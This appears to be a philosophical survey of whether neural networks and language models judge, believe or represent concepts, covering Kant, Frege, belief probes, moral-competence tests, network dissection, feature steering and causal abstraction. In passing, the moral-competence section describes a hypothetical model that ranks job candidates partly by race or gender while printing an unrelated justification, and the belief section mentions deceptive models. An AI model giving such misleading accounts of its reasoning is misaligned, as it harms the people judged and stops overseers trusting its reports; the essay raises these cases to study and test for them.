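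Seo argues that softmax leads people to treat every output as a judgment of possibility. In one example, a network receives two truth values and has to output 1 exactly when they differ. For a person, the answer follows necessarily from the inputs. The network may arrive at it by classification and return a number such as 0.98, just as it might for a picture of a dog. Readers can't tell from that number whether the answer is logically necessary or a likely guess.

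Seo is right about that, but a probability is not the same as a problematic judgment. As he notes, "We can draw a circle" is a judgment of possibility with no number attached. A forecaster can also flatly assert that there is a 70 per cent chance of rain. Softmax preserves the order of the scores, so a program that acts on the highest one would do the same without it. Softmax therefore can't turn a firm judgment into a tentative one, although it may change how people read the result.

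### Which ambiguities belong to the system

Looking inside the network resolves some of these ambiguities. Two classifiers could sort dogs, cats and cars equally well but compute their scores differently. In classifier A, each category's score is 4 when the network finds features of that category and −4 when it doesn't. Classifier B works the same way for cats and cars, but its score for "dog" is always 0.

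| | Scores for a dog photograph (dog, cat, car) | Output for "dog" | Scores for a chair photograph | Output for "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 4, −4, −4 | 0.999 | −4, −4, −4 | 0.333 |
| Classifier B | 0, −4, −4 | 0.965 | 0, −4, −4 | 0.965 |

"Neither cat nor car" is a good description of what "dog" means in classifier B and a poor one for classifier A. An engineer could discover the difference by testing the classifiers on a chair or inspecting their scores, so the ambiguity came from her ignorance of the system. Even so, classifier B simply has a score that never changes; it doesn't reason by elimination as a detective would.

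The distinction between "not a face" and "non-face" is useful to logicians when the subject may not exist. "Pegasus is not tame" is arguably true because there is no Pegasus, while "Pegasus is non-tame" is arguably false because it ascribes a property to nothing. The face classifier, however, always receives an image and can't represent the absence of a subject. Its activations and later effects would be the same under either reading, so the people who interpret it choose between them. The same is true of quantity, since the classifier handles one image at a time and has no state that stands for all images of a type.

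For Kant, every judgment has a form under each heading. If readers supply some of these forms, the natural Kantian conclusion is that the classifier makes no judgment. Seo avoids this conclusion by asking only whether a system performs some of the functions of judgment. He thinks partial similarity is enough for an "AI judgment", which might have properties that human judgments lack. This use of the word is consistent, but we still need to know which similarities matter, because a smoke alarm also has something in common with a person who judges that there is a fire.

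### Justification, predication and self-consciousness

Schubbach (2019), in *Judging Machines*, accepts that deep networks judge and uses Kant's analysis to specify what kind of judgment they can make. He emphasises that their abilities come from training. The earlier program that printed "5009 is a prime number" followed a rule, and anyone who checks the rule can see why its answer is right. A trained network has no such predefined procedure, so its outputs need a different kind of justification. This difference doesn't show that networks judge. A thermometer makes no judgments, yet people also have to justify relying on it, by checking it against known temperatures.

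In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever ask what it would take for SmartCredit to say that Lucie is high risk. One state would have to stand for Lucie and another for being high risk, but listing the two wouldn't amount to saying that she is high risk. Something must also apply the property to her, which philosophers call predication. The philosopher Scott Soames treats predication as something a thinker does, and he thinks a person can do it without commitment, as when she merely entertains the thought that Lucie is high risk. Peter Hanks holds that predication itself involves commitment.

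Cappelen and Dever propose explaining predication by a state's function, as teleosemantics explains content, and look for a similar account of commitment. This makes Frege's distinction easier to apply to machines, because the same content could have two roles in one system. A car's route planner might represent a stop sign at the next corner in a state that operates the brakes, or in a state it uses only to compare possible routes. The first role is more like judging and the second more like supposing. But a thermostat also has a state whose function is to control what happens next, and few people would say it is committed to the claim that the room is cold. The account also inherits the difficulty that designers, owners and training can give a state different functions.

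Richard Evans, a researcher at DeepMind, has tried to build more of Kant's theory into a program. He describes the result, the Apperception Engine, in a chapter of *Kant and Artificial Intelligence* (Kim and Schönecker, 2022). The program tries to interpret a sequence of sensory readings as evidence of a world in which objects persist, their attributes change and general laws govern the changes. Compston (2024), in a review of the collection, lists the six basic relations that Evans uses in place of Kant's own list:

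- containment: one thing is in another;
- comparison: one thing is, for instance, brighter than another;
- inherence: an object has an attribute;
- succession: one state follows another through cause and effect;
- simultaneity: things happen at the same moment;
- incompatibility: things can't both happen at the same place and time.

Suppose a sensor reports red, green, red, green. A classifier would label each reading separately. A program organised around Evans's relations could interpret the readings as states of one lamp that keeps existing, can't be red and green at once, and changes colour according to a rule. Inherence is close to predication, so such a program has more of the structure of a judgment than a classifier with a single output.

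The program still falls well short of Kant's account. Compston notes that it receives the whole sequence at once, not as a continuous stream, covers only part of the table of judgments and has no self-consciousness. He also finds the description of Evans's experiment too unclear to show how well the approach works.

Sorin Baiasu argues in the same collection that cognition in Kant's sense requires self-consciousness and that AI systems lack it. Kant held that "I think" must be able to accompany all of a person's representations. A person must be able to recognise her thoughts as her own to combine them into one view of the world. In another chapter, Tobias Schlicht quotes the Kant scholar Henry Allison, who objects that treating cognition as elaborate information processing leaves out its "self-conscious, apperceptive character".

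The strength of this objection depends on what self-consciousness involves. If it involves felt awareness, we can't assess the objection without first deciding whether machines can be conscious. A less demanding version requires only that a system treat its judgments as its own, so that it revises one when it finds that two conflict. Researchers can test for this kind of self-correction. GPT-4o seemed to fall short when it offered "soft" as a rhyme for "out" and then, in a separate query, recognised that the words don't rhyme. Compston doubts that anyone has shown that machines will never acquire self-consciousness.

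### Four standards for belief in language models

A judgment is an act that may produce a belief, which is a lasting state. Research on language models has mostly concerned beliefs. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes looking inside a model for something like a tag that marks a sentence as true or false. The model must also use the tag to work out what to print. Such a tag would roughly correspond to Frege's judgment stroke.

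Herrmann and Levinstein look for beliefs inside the model partly because some ordinary ways of finding out what a person believes don't work on a model. An economist can learn which of two events a person thinks more likely by asking them to choose which one to bet on, but a model can't receive the winnings and may not care about them. Herrmann and Levinstein also thought that language models' behaviour was too limited to reveal stable beliefs. That reason is weaker now that models carry out long tasks on computers.

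Herrmann and Levinstein reject the argument that a language model can't have beliefs because training only rewards it for predicting text. Natural selection favoured human ancestors who left more offspring, yet people came to track the truth about some things because it helped them do so. Tracking the truth might similarly help a model predict text. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for deciding whether a model does this, each of which a representation can meet to different degrees.

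**Accuracy.** The tags should mostly be right about facts that the model could be expected to know. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes, small models that predict a property from a network's activations, to tell true sentences from false ones. The probes were accurate on sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly", but none of the sentences contained negations. When Levinstein and Herrmann added sentences such as "Penguins cannot fly", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, even after some training on other negated sentences. The probes had evidently found a feature that correlated with truth in the original sentences, much as snow correlated with wolves in the photographs.

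Judgment requires coherence. If a model gives "Paris is in France" a probability of 0.9, it should give "Paris is not in France" about 0.1. It should also give the same probability to "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "The dog is to the left of the cup". Researchers can test coherence without knowing the truth. Nobody knows whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars, but a model that gave both "even" and "odd" a probability of 0.7 would be incoherent.

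Collin Burns and colleagues used a version of coherence to search for beliefs, but Levinstein and Herrmann found that this method also failed on sentences containing negations. One reason is that properties other than truth can be coherent. For most familiar facts, "most Westerners believe this" applies to either a sentence or its negation, but not both. A probe could therefore pass the coherence test by detecting that property instead of truth.

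**Uniformity** requires a model to mark truth in the same way whether a sentence is about cities, numbers or people. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found evidence against this. The direction in activation space that separated true sentences from false ones sometimes differed even between positive and negative statements about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein call this weak evidence, and they require uniformity mainly because it lets researchers read a model's beliefs. A model that marked truth in ten different ways might still track the truth, but researchers who had found only one of those ways couldn't read the beliefs marked in the others.

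The tag must affect the model's output in the way a belief would. Marks and Tegmark altered the activations that seemed to mark a statement as true and checked how this changed the model's probabilities of answering "True" or "False". If the model became systematically less accurate, that would be evidence that it had been using those activations to encode truth.

Herrmann and Levinstein illustrate a broader test with a model that advises someone to take an umbrella when going out in the rain. If researchers changed its representation of "Umbrellas help keep people dry" from true to false and the model then recommended a newspaper instead, it had probably been using that belief to give advice. No comprehensive test of this kind exists yet. One would be hard to design because an honest model and a deceptive one would both do better with true beliefs but would produce different outputs.

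Frege's distinction suggests another test. If a prompt begins "Suppose that Paris is in Italy", the model should be able to reason from that supposition and still tag "Paris is in Italy" as false. If the tag changed to "true", it would indicate what was being assumed in the conversation rather than what the model believed.

The evidence on the four standards, from experiments in 2022 to 2024, is therefore mixed. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that language models may have no representation that meets these standards. If so, Herrmann and Levinstein think it would not be very useful to say that models have beliefs. They also leave open how stable beliefs must be over time.

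### Going Whole Hog

In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) defend a much bolder view, that ChatGPT has beliefs, desires and knowledge. Their earlier book set aside whether a machine could have a mind in the full sense. They now start from ordinary observations instead of activations, such as that ChatGPT understands and answers the question when someone asks it for the capital of France. They then use the connections between mental states to argue that a system that can do such things must have many other mental states too. For example, answering a question ordinarily requires understanding it and having some belief about the answer.

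Much of Cappelen and Dever's case consists of replies to sceptics. They call it a fallacy to describe a language model as "just autocomplete". A hundred-dollar bill is dyed linen and cotton, but it doesn't follow that it is just dyed linen and cotton. A critic might add that predicting text explains everything the model does. Cappelen and Dever reply that if "everything" includes understanding questions, the critic has conceded that the model understands them. If it doesn't, the critic has assumed that the model doesn't understand them, which is the point in dispute.

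Cappelen and Dever also deny that poor performance shows a system has no mind. Small children give irrelevant answers and make things up, but nobody concludes that they have no beliefs. Cappelen and Dever imagine aliens with perfect memories who decide that humans have no minds because humans can't remember everything that happened 742 days ago. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a few strange errors show that a model believes nothing. But errors can still be evidence that the model lacks a particular belief, or that its answers don't come from a stable belief.

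Refuting these arguments against belief doesn't show that ChatGPT has beliefs. The positive case depends on the opening observations, and Frege's actor shows why they may not be enough. A model asked to play a medieval astronomer may explain fluently that the sun goes round the earth. An observer who saw only that passage couldn't tell whether the model believed it. Cappelen and Dever could reply that people recognise actors by looking at more of their behaviour, and that a model may drop the role when asked. But the case for belief would then depend on how consistently the model answers across different situations, so a single correct answer about France would establish very little.

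Others object that belief requires something ChatGPT lacks, such as a body or a connection between its words and the world. Cappelen and Dever discuss eight of these objections, or "games of lack". Someone who thinks ChatGPT has beliefs can deny that belief requires the feature or show that ChatGPT has it. They can also reverse the argument and conclude that ChatGPT must have the feature because it has beliefs and belief requires the feature. The reversed argument is valid, but it won't persuade anyone who doubts that ChatGPT has beliefs.

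*Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) agrees that traditional theories build in assumptions about human beings, but argues that Cappelen and Dever leave important questions unexplored. It describes a speaker, Dr. X, who accidentally says something they don't mean. We can usually explain a person's slip by what they believed and were trying to say. Anyone who holds that ChatGPT means what it says should also be able to explain what would count as ChatGPT saying something it didn't mean. Without that explanation, it is hard to distinguish a false belief from an output that expresses no belief.

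*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) argues that two common arguments against attributing mental states to language models are not decisive, and that ordinary practice gives us some reason to attribute undemanding states such as beliefs. Other evidence can outweigh that reason, and the paper recommends more caution about consciousness. This position seems easier to defend than the whole-hog view, because it allows a model to have some beliefs without being a complete agent on a par with people.

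### Moral judgment

Moral questions show why it matters how a system reaches an answer. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant describes a shopkeeper who charges everyone the same fair price, even a child who could easily be cheated. He may do so only because honesty is good for business. If so, his prices are right, but they give us little reason to expect him to stay honest when cheating would be more profitable.

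In *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (*Nature*, 2026), Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues draw a similar distinction between moral performance, which means producing morally appropriate outputs, and moral competence, which means producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. They argue that researchers need to assess competence to predict how a model will behave and to decide how far people should trust it. UAB, the American university where one co-author works, mentions the allocation of organs for transplant as a decision for which this would matter.

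Suppose a model has to choose which of two patients should receive a liver, and in all 100 test cases the patient in greater need happens to be described first. A model that always chose the first patient would score 100 per cent without considering need. Researchers could expose this by reversing the order. They could also check that the model's answers depend on a patient's medical need and not on the patient's name, by changing each separately. Haas and colleagues recommend adversarial tests, designed to make an apparent competence fail, as well as tests for positive evidence of it.

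Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, object that many existing tests mainly check whether a model's answers match human judgments. Handoko, Siegel and Lee (2026), in *MoReBench*, try to assess the reasoning as well as the outcome. But even good written reasoning may not be what produced the answer. Herrmann and Levinstein give the example of a model that recommends job candidates partly because of their race or gender but prints an unrelated justification. Graders who read only the justification would miss this, but changing only the candidate's race or gender in an application could reveal it.

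Researchers also disagree about what to measure. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence* notes that tests define moral competence differently and so give different results for the same abilities. Haas and colleagues add that moral views differ between places, which makes it hard to set one standard for a model used around the world. A model might reject a common answer because it weighs a consideration the test's designers overlooked. It would then lose marks for performance even if its competence was good.

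Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, criticise tests whose scenarios make the morally important facts obvious. They found that language models generally did better than people without expertise in ethics on familiar kinds of scenario, but several models did worse than people when the important facts were hidden among irrelevant details.

Kilov and colleagues also want tests of whether a model detects that it lacks necessary information. In the transplant case, a model might check whether both patients have agreed to the operation before recommending either. A formula that ranked patients by medical need would respond to a morally relevant fact, but it would return a ranking even if nobody had asked the patients. A model that reliably withheld its answer until it had the missing fact would provide better evidence of judgment, because it could consider a recommendation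 without yet accepting it.

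## When an internal state represents a concept

Two classifiers can give the same labels while computing them differently, and the reasons a language model gives for an answer may not be what produced it. Many researchers therefore look for concepts inside the network. They report finding units for airplanes or a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and say the network represents these things. That claim may mean very little, because people in machine learning often call any activation a "representation". In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding uses the word more strictly, for a state that stands for a property and helps explain how the system performs its task.

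In one example, BERT, an early language model, wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. A researcher suggests that BERT took "waltzes" to be a verb. To test whether this is true, we first need to say what it means for something inside BERT to represent a word as a verb.

### Why correlation is too weak

Suppose one unit in StopSignDetector is active exactly when the image contains a stop sign, but all its outgoing weights are zero. The unit's activity correlates perfectly with the presence of a stop sign, but it can't affect the light, so it can't help explain why the light blinks.

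Correlations are also too easy to find. Any layer that produces different activations for different images preserves all the information in each image. If carrying information about something were enough to represent it, that layer would represent the number of clouds in the sky and the make of every parked car, as well as stop signs.

Neuroscientists face a similar problem. People see flashes when they press on their closed eyes, because neurons in the retina respond to pressure as well as light. Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa point out in *Ambiguity in the Concept of Representation* that scientists say these neurons represent light, not pressure, because only the response to light is connected with the function of seeing.

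Correlation also cannot explain how a representation can be false, as the disjunction problem showed. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) defines information as whatever someone can learn from a thing's causal history, and information in this sense is always true.

### Two conditions or three

According to Freiesleben, a part of a model represents a learned concept if the part becomes active when the model receives instances of the concept, and if removing or altering the part removes or changes the concept's effect on the model's predictions. For example, a part that represents addition would be active whenever the network adds, and without it the network would fail at sums it could do before. His notion of representation comes from scientific models rather than minds. In Newton's law of gravity, the variable *m* represents mass because increasing it increases the predicted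 pull. He expects most representations to meet the two conditions only approximately.

Harding proposes three conditions, which she calls information, use and misrepresentation. She regards them as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as a definition. The table lists them beside Freiesleben's.

| | Freiesleben | Harding |
|---|---|---|
| Link to the concept | The part is active for instances of the concept | A probe can read the property off the activations |
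| Effect on the output | Removing or altering the part removes or changes the concept's function | Reducing the information about the property makes the output worse in an expected way |
| Possibility of error | No condition | Correcting a wrong activation would improve the output |

Harding's first condition is easier to meet. A unit that fell silent at every stop sign and was active otherwise would carry as much information as one that did the reverse, but it would fail Freiesleben's first condition. Harding measures information with the formula

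I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about the property before anyone sees the activations, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If half the words in a text are nouns and half are verbs, H(Z) is 1 bit. A probe with an average loss of 0.2 bits shows that no more than 0.2 bits of uncertainty remain, so the activations carry at least 0.8 bits about which words are nouns.

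Harding is stricter about the second condition. One set of activations can carry information about many properties, so an attempt to erase one may damage another. She therefore requires the intervention to leave information about other properties roughly as it was. She also requires the output to get worse in a way that fits the property. For example, a model continuing "The man with the children" might give "is" a probability of 99 per cent and "are" 1 per cent. If erasing the information about singular and plural changes this to 50 and 50, the model was probably using that information. If the model instead gives "was" 99 per cent and "were" 1 per cent, its output has changed, but not in a way that fits the property, because the singular verb is still far more probable.

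The third condition covers cases like the "waltzes" example. An experimenter would alter the activations so that probes classify "waltzes" as a noun, again without changing other information. If BERT then rated the sentence as more likely to be grammatical, its original activations had misrepresented the word.

Harding includes the condition about misrepresentation because people want to explain a model's failures as well as its successes. Yetman leaves it out in *Representation in large language models* (2025). He argues that representation and misrepresentation don't explain anything by themselves, so a test for representations needn't mention error. Yetman also wants a general account, whereas Harding's conditions are relative to a task the researcher has chosen.

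That relativity limits what the third condition can show. To correct an activation, the experimenter needs to know the right answer, which comes from whoever set the task. If people have labelled a toy octagon "no stop sign", correcting the detector means pushing its activations towards "no stop sign". The test can then show that the detector has a state that, if corrected, would help with that task, but not that the state was about stop signs rather than red octagons before anyone set the task. We would still need a theory of content to show that. Harding accepts that what a state represents may sometimes be indeterminate. If white lines and stop signs always go together in the training data, and no intervention can change the information about one without changing the information about the other, there may be no fact about which of them the activations represent.

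### Probes and control tasks

A typical experiment with a probe has four steps:

1. People label a collection of inputs for the property, for instance by marking the part of speech of every word.
2. The researchers run the inputs through the network and record the activations at one layer. They don't change the network's weights.
3. They train the probe to predict the labels from these activations alone.
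4. They test the probe on inputs that it has not seen.

A high score does not by itself show that the network encodes the property, because the probe also learns during the experiment, and a powerful enough probe can learn almost anything from activations that preserve the input. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. The experiments used activations from ELMo, an earlier language model, and a standard collection of English sentences in which each word has one of 45 part-of-speech tags.

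For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a tag at random. "Cat" might always get tag 17 and "ran" tag 3, whatever the sentence. Nothing about grammar helps with this task. A probe can succeed only by identifying the word and remembering its tag. Hewitt and Liang then define

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

The table shows the results for the first layer of ELMo. A linear probe computes only weighted sums of the activations, followed by a softmax. The other two probes have a layer of units between the activations and the output.

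| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Much smaller hidden layer | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes predict parts of speech about equally well. But the large one could also memorise arbitrary tags for nearly all the words, so its score on the real task is weak evidence about what ELMo encodes. Many English words nearly always have the same part of speech, so a probe that memorised the usual one for each word would do well even if ELMo did not encode grammar.

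Low selectivity shows only that a probe could have succeeded by memorising. The probes' errors give some further evidence. The large probe often labelled "Systems" in the company name "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, and the linear probe made this mistake much less often. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the large probe itself combined the final *s* with the fact that the word was part of a name. If so, the combination came from the probe rather than from ELMo.

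Selectivity can also change which layer seems to encode a property. Linear probes for parts of speech scored 97.2 per cent on ELMo's first layer, 96.6 on its second, and 96.3 on a version of the network whose context-sensitive layers had never been trained. The second layer had the highest selectivity, at 31.4, compared with 26.0 for the first and 20.6 for the untrained version, even though its accuracy was lower than the first layer's and barely above the untrained version's. Probes on the second layer apparently relied less on recognising individual words.

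In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020), Voita and Titov instead measure the length of the shortest message that would convey the labels to someone who already has the activations. The message can be short if the activations encode the property in a simple way, but it is long if it has to include a memorised list of words and tags.

According to Harding, such methods have two uses that researchers tend to confuse. They can help locate the layers where a property is easiest to read, and they can narrow down which probes resemble what the rest of the network does with the activations. The second use assumes that the rest of the network doesn't work by memorising, which is plausible for grammar but may be false for facts that a model can store only one at a time.

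Even the most selective probe shows only what information can be extracted from the activations. To test whether the network uses that information, researchers try to erase it. Ravfogel and colleagues developed a method that trains a linear probe, deletes the part of the activations it relied on, and repeats these steps on what is left until no linear probe succeeds. If the network's output then gets worse in the expected way, the network was probably using the information.

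Harding identifies two weaknesses in this method. First, a non-linear probe can still recover the property after the deletions, so if the output doesn't change, the network may be using what is left. Second, the deletions may remove information about other properties, so if the output gets worse, the loss of the target property may not be the reason. Later layers may also have back-up mechanisms that hide the effect of any intervention.

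### Thirty-seven airplane units

Probes can draw on a whole layer. Network dissection looks for concepts in single units, and David Bau and colleagues introduced it in *Network Dissection* (2017). They used a collection of images in which people had outlined colours, textures, objects and other things pixel by pixel. A unit here is one channel of an image network, which applies the same weights at every position in the image and so produces a map of activations. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) describes the procedure. Researchers run every image through the network, keep only the positions where the unit's activation is in its top 0.5 per cent, and enlarge the resulting map to the size of the image. They then compare the highlighted region with the region people outlined for a concept such as "airplane":

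overlap = area in both regions ÷ area in at least one of them

An overlap of 1 is a perfect match. Bau and colleagues count a unit as a detector for a concept if its overlap is greater than 0.04.

Freiesleben finds this unimpressive. He reports that even the best examples in the paper reach only about 0.3, and that in ResNet, the network with the most detectors, only a small fraction of units pass the threshold for any concept. Only about a quarter of the concepts match any unit, while "airplane" matches up to 37 units.

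The low threshold is somewhat stricter than it sounds. Suppose that airplanes cover 5 per cent of the total image area. A unit highlights only 0.5 per cent of that area, so even if every highlighted pixel were on an airplane, its overlap would be 0.5 ÷ 5, or 0.1. To reach 0.04, about 42 per cent of the highlighted area would have to be on airplanes, compared with 5 per cent for a unit that highlighted places at random. Such a unit is clearly more responsive to airplanes than to most other things. But calling it an airplane detector without qualification would be misleading, because more than half of what it highlights is something else.

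Freiesleben also complains that the threshold comes without further explanation, though Bau and colleagues do say that their qualitative results don't depend on it. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), a follow-up, explains that a different threshold changes how many units count as detectors but leaves the ranking of networks stable. This supports comparisons, such as the claim that one network has more detectors than another, but not the claim that a particular unit is a detector, which depends on the threshold.

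Bau and colleagues had another reason to think that single units matter. They used a rotation to mix the activations of different units without losing information, and found that fewer concepts matched the mixed units. So having many units to choose from doesn't explain the match between the original units and concepts.

None of this shows what the units do. Freiesleben cites a later experiment in which Zhou and colleagues removed units. He reports that this had little effect on overall accuracy but reduced accuracy on the affected category by about 8 per cent on average, and by 50 per cent in one extreme case. He infers that removing all 37 airplane units would probably make ResNet only slightly worse at detecting airplanes, and he takes this as evidence that the units don't represent the concept.

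That inference is weak, and Freiesleben cites no experiment that removed all 37 units. Suppose the network detects an airplane whenever at least one of them is active. Removing any single unit would then have almost no effect, because the others would still respond, but removing all of them would destroy the ability. The small effect of each removal counts against the claim that any one unit represents airplanes by itself, which is his main target, but not against the claim that the group does.

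Leavitt and Morcos trained image-classifying networks while discouraging individual units from responding to particular categories. These networks did as well as or better than networks trained without this pressure. Encouraging units to specialise made performance worse. Evidently a network can classify images well without having a unit for each concept.

Freiesleben lists Räz, in a 2023 paper, among those who find the evidence for concepts in single units compelling. Räz's 2022 review is more guarded, though he thinks the results are evidence about inference as well as sorting. Bau and colleagues found airplane units in a network trained to recognise scenes without "airplane" as a label. These units helped the network recognise both airfields and hangars. Räz takes a concept shared by several categories in this way as evidence that the network represents relations between concepts, such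 as that airfields have airplanes.

He also concludes that "our ability to identify concepts is severely limited". Network dissection can choose only from the concepts that people have outlined. If a unit responds to something else, it will score poorly and the method can't identify what it responds to. Concepts may also be spread over several layers, where a search of single units would miss them. Räz recommends applying several methods to the same network, since agreement between methods with different weaknesses would be better evidence than any one alone. But several of the methods share the weakness of identifying a concept only by its examples, so agreement between them would be less helpful.

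### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

Researchers studying language models have mostly moved from single units to directions. If a layer has two units with activations 3 and 1, the strength of the direction (0.8, 0.6) is 3 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.6, which is 3. A real layer has thousands of units, each of which can contribute to many directions, so a model can have far more directions than units. Researchers call a direction a feature if it seems to correspond to something meaningful. They often find features with sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many directions, only a few of which are active at once.

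Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that such features are signs of conceptual understanding, which they define as connecting the many ways a thing can appear. A model's input might describe the Golden Gate Bridge as "San Francisco's most famous landmark" or as an orange bridge, in any of dozens of languages, or show it in a photograph. Treating all of these as the same bridge helps the model predict the text that follows.

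In 2024, Templeton and colleagues found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet. It became active when the bridge was mentioned in various languages or shown in images. It might also be weakly active for similar bridges, but it reached its highest values only for this one, so it is more likely to represent the Golden Gate Bridge than bridges or landmarks in general. Other features are more abstract. One responded to trains, ferries, tunnels and even wormholes. In a study by Tarng and colleagues, a feature for eyes responded to the colon in a typed smiley face and to lines of code that draw eyes.

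Beckmann and Queloz accept that a sceptic could call all this correlation, because any system that predicts text efficiently will have internal variables that correlate with things in the world. They therefore rely on a further experiment, in which Templeton and colleagues raised the feature's value and the model began to bring every conversation round to the Golden Gate Bridge. When Templeton and colleagues held the feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, it answered that it was the bridge.

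The experiment showed that raising the feature is enough to make the model produce text about the bridge. That rules out a mere correlation, like that of the unit with no outgoing connections. Since Freiesleben's second condition mentions altering a part as well as removing it, the feature arguably meets both his conditions. But the experiment doesn't show that the model needs the feature to answer ordinary questions. To find out, researchers could set the feature to zero and ask what the orange bridge in San Francisco is called. If the model did worse on this question, but no worse on questions about the Brooklyn Bridge, the feature would come much closer to meeting Harding's condition of use.

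The size of the change is also a problem. Harding warns that an intervention may push activations so far from their usual values that the later layers behave strangely. Steering at ten times the normal maximum could plausibly do this, and the model did behave strangely when it claimed to be a bridge. Milder steering would be better evidence of what the feature does in normal use.

Beckmann and Queloz suggest that the odd answer is also relevant to error, because the model applied "Golden Gate Bridge" to something that isn't the bridge. However, the experimenters caused this mistake. It would be a better example of misrepresentation if the feature became active at the wrong moment without anyone's interference, and turning it down improved the answer. Beckmann and Queloz take their standard of error from the view, defended by Coelho Mollo and Millière, that training gives internal states functions.

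Beckmann and Queloz place the ability to link one feature to another at a second level of understanding. For example, a model at this level would connect its feature for Michael Jordan to its feature for basketball players. An inferentialist would say that the bridge feature counts as a concept only if it has such links. The first level is closer to recognition, although it covers both words and pictures, which the stop-sign detector could not do. Beckmann and Queloz say only that the model has a functional analogue of conceptual understanding, and that models also use simpler statistical tricks.

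### Matching a network to an algorithm

Causal abstraction, a more ambitious method, tests whether a network carries out a particular algorithm, including its intermediate steps. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) use a task with four items, arranged in two pairs. The right answer is "yes" if the items are equal in both pairs or in neither. One natural algorithm checks whether the items in the first pair are equal, does the same for the second pair, and then compares the results.

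A researcher can test whether the network does the same by running it on two inputs and replacing part of its internal state for the first input with the corresponding part for the second. The table shows what the algorithm predicts when the result for the left pair comes from the second input.

| | Left pair equal? | Right pair equal? | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First input: A, A, B, C | yes | no | no |
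| Second input: D, E, F, F | no | yes | no |
| First input with the left result from the second | no | no | yes |

The researcher picks the part of the network's activations that supposedly stores the left result, copies it from the second run into the first and lets the network finish. If the answer changes to "yes", the network behaves as the algorithm predicts. This is stronger evidence than a probe's success, because neither input would have produced "yes" by itself. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps for which the network gives the predicted answer. With two possible answers, guessing would give about 50 per cent.

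A variable of the algorithm needn't correspond to a particular group of units, so researchers first use an alignment map to turn the activations into a new list of numbers. They swap some of these numbers, then run the map in reverse to get activations that the network can use. The definition of causal abstraction allows both linear maps, which can only rotate or reflect the space of activations, and non-linear maps, which can bend it in complicated ways.

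Sutter and colleagues prove that, with no limit on the map, a network that performs a task can be matched to every algorithm for that task. They make five assumptions:

- there are finitely many possible inputs, or at most as many as there are whole numbers;
- different inputs always lead to different activations in every layer;
- every layer has some activations that would produce each possible output;
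- the network has enough room, in the right order, for the algorithm's steps;
- the network gives the right answers.

The second and third assumptions may fail in some networks, but Sutter and colleagues argue that they hold approximately in practice.

The result holds because a complicated enough map can carry out the algorithm itself. Each input produces different activations, so the map can identify the input from them and work out the value that the algorithm would have at that step. The rest of the network can produce every output, so the map can then supply activations that lead it to the answer the algorithm predicts. Similarly, someone who writes a codebook after seeing a page of a telephone directory can make that page decode into any message of the same length.

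A stop-sign detector might use either of two algorithms. One checks whether something is red and whether it is octagonal, then combines the results. The other checks for a white line across the road and for a junction. If both algorithms give the network's answers on every permitted image, and the assumptions hold, unrestricted maps will show that the detector carries out both. The method would then give no evidence about which concepts the detector uses.

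The experiments suggest that this problem is practical as well as theoretical. Sutter and colleagues used linear maps on a small trained network and could match the first two layers much better than the third, which seemed to show where the network stored the results. With non-linear maps, the match was nearly perfect in every layer. Their most complex map still achieved a match of over 80 per cent on a network with random weights, which had learned nothing about equality.

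They also tested small language models from the Pythia family on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". The algorithm chooses a name based on which pattern the order of names follows. Only the larger models learned the task, but non-linear maps matched the algorithm to models of every size they tested, and the match was perfect for untrained models. An untrained model has no concept of a recipient to discover, so the match must have come from the map.

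The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone can find it. On the equality task, another algorithm, which copies the first item and uses it later, never got far above 50 per cent with any of the maps. Sutter and colleagues think the map was too small.

### Are linear maps enough?

An obvious reply is to allow only simple maps. Probing researchers reached a similar conclusion when they found that large probes could memorise, and many now assume that concepts in language models correspond to linear directions. The experiments by Sutter and colleagues give this some support. In the largest Pythia model they tested, the match under linear maps rose during training roughly in step with the model's success at the task, while the most complex map gave a nearly perfect match from the start. They admit this makes the linear view attractive, but say they can't turn the intuition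 into an argument.

Each unit in a neural network computes a weighted sum of the activations in the layer before it. A unit can therefore directly use any property that a weighted sum can pick out, while extracting other properties takes further computation. On one view, this means that a layer represents a property only if it encodes the property in a form that the next layer can use directly.

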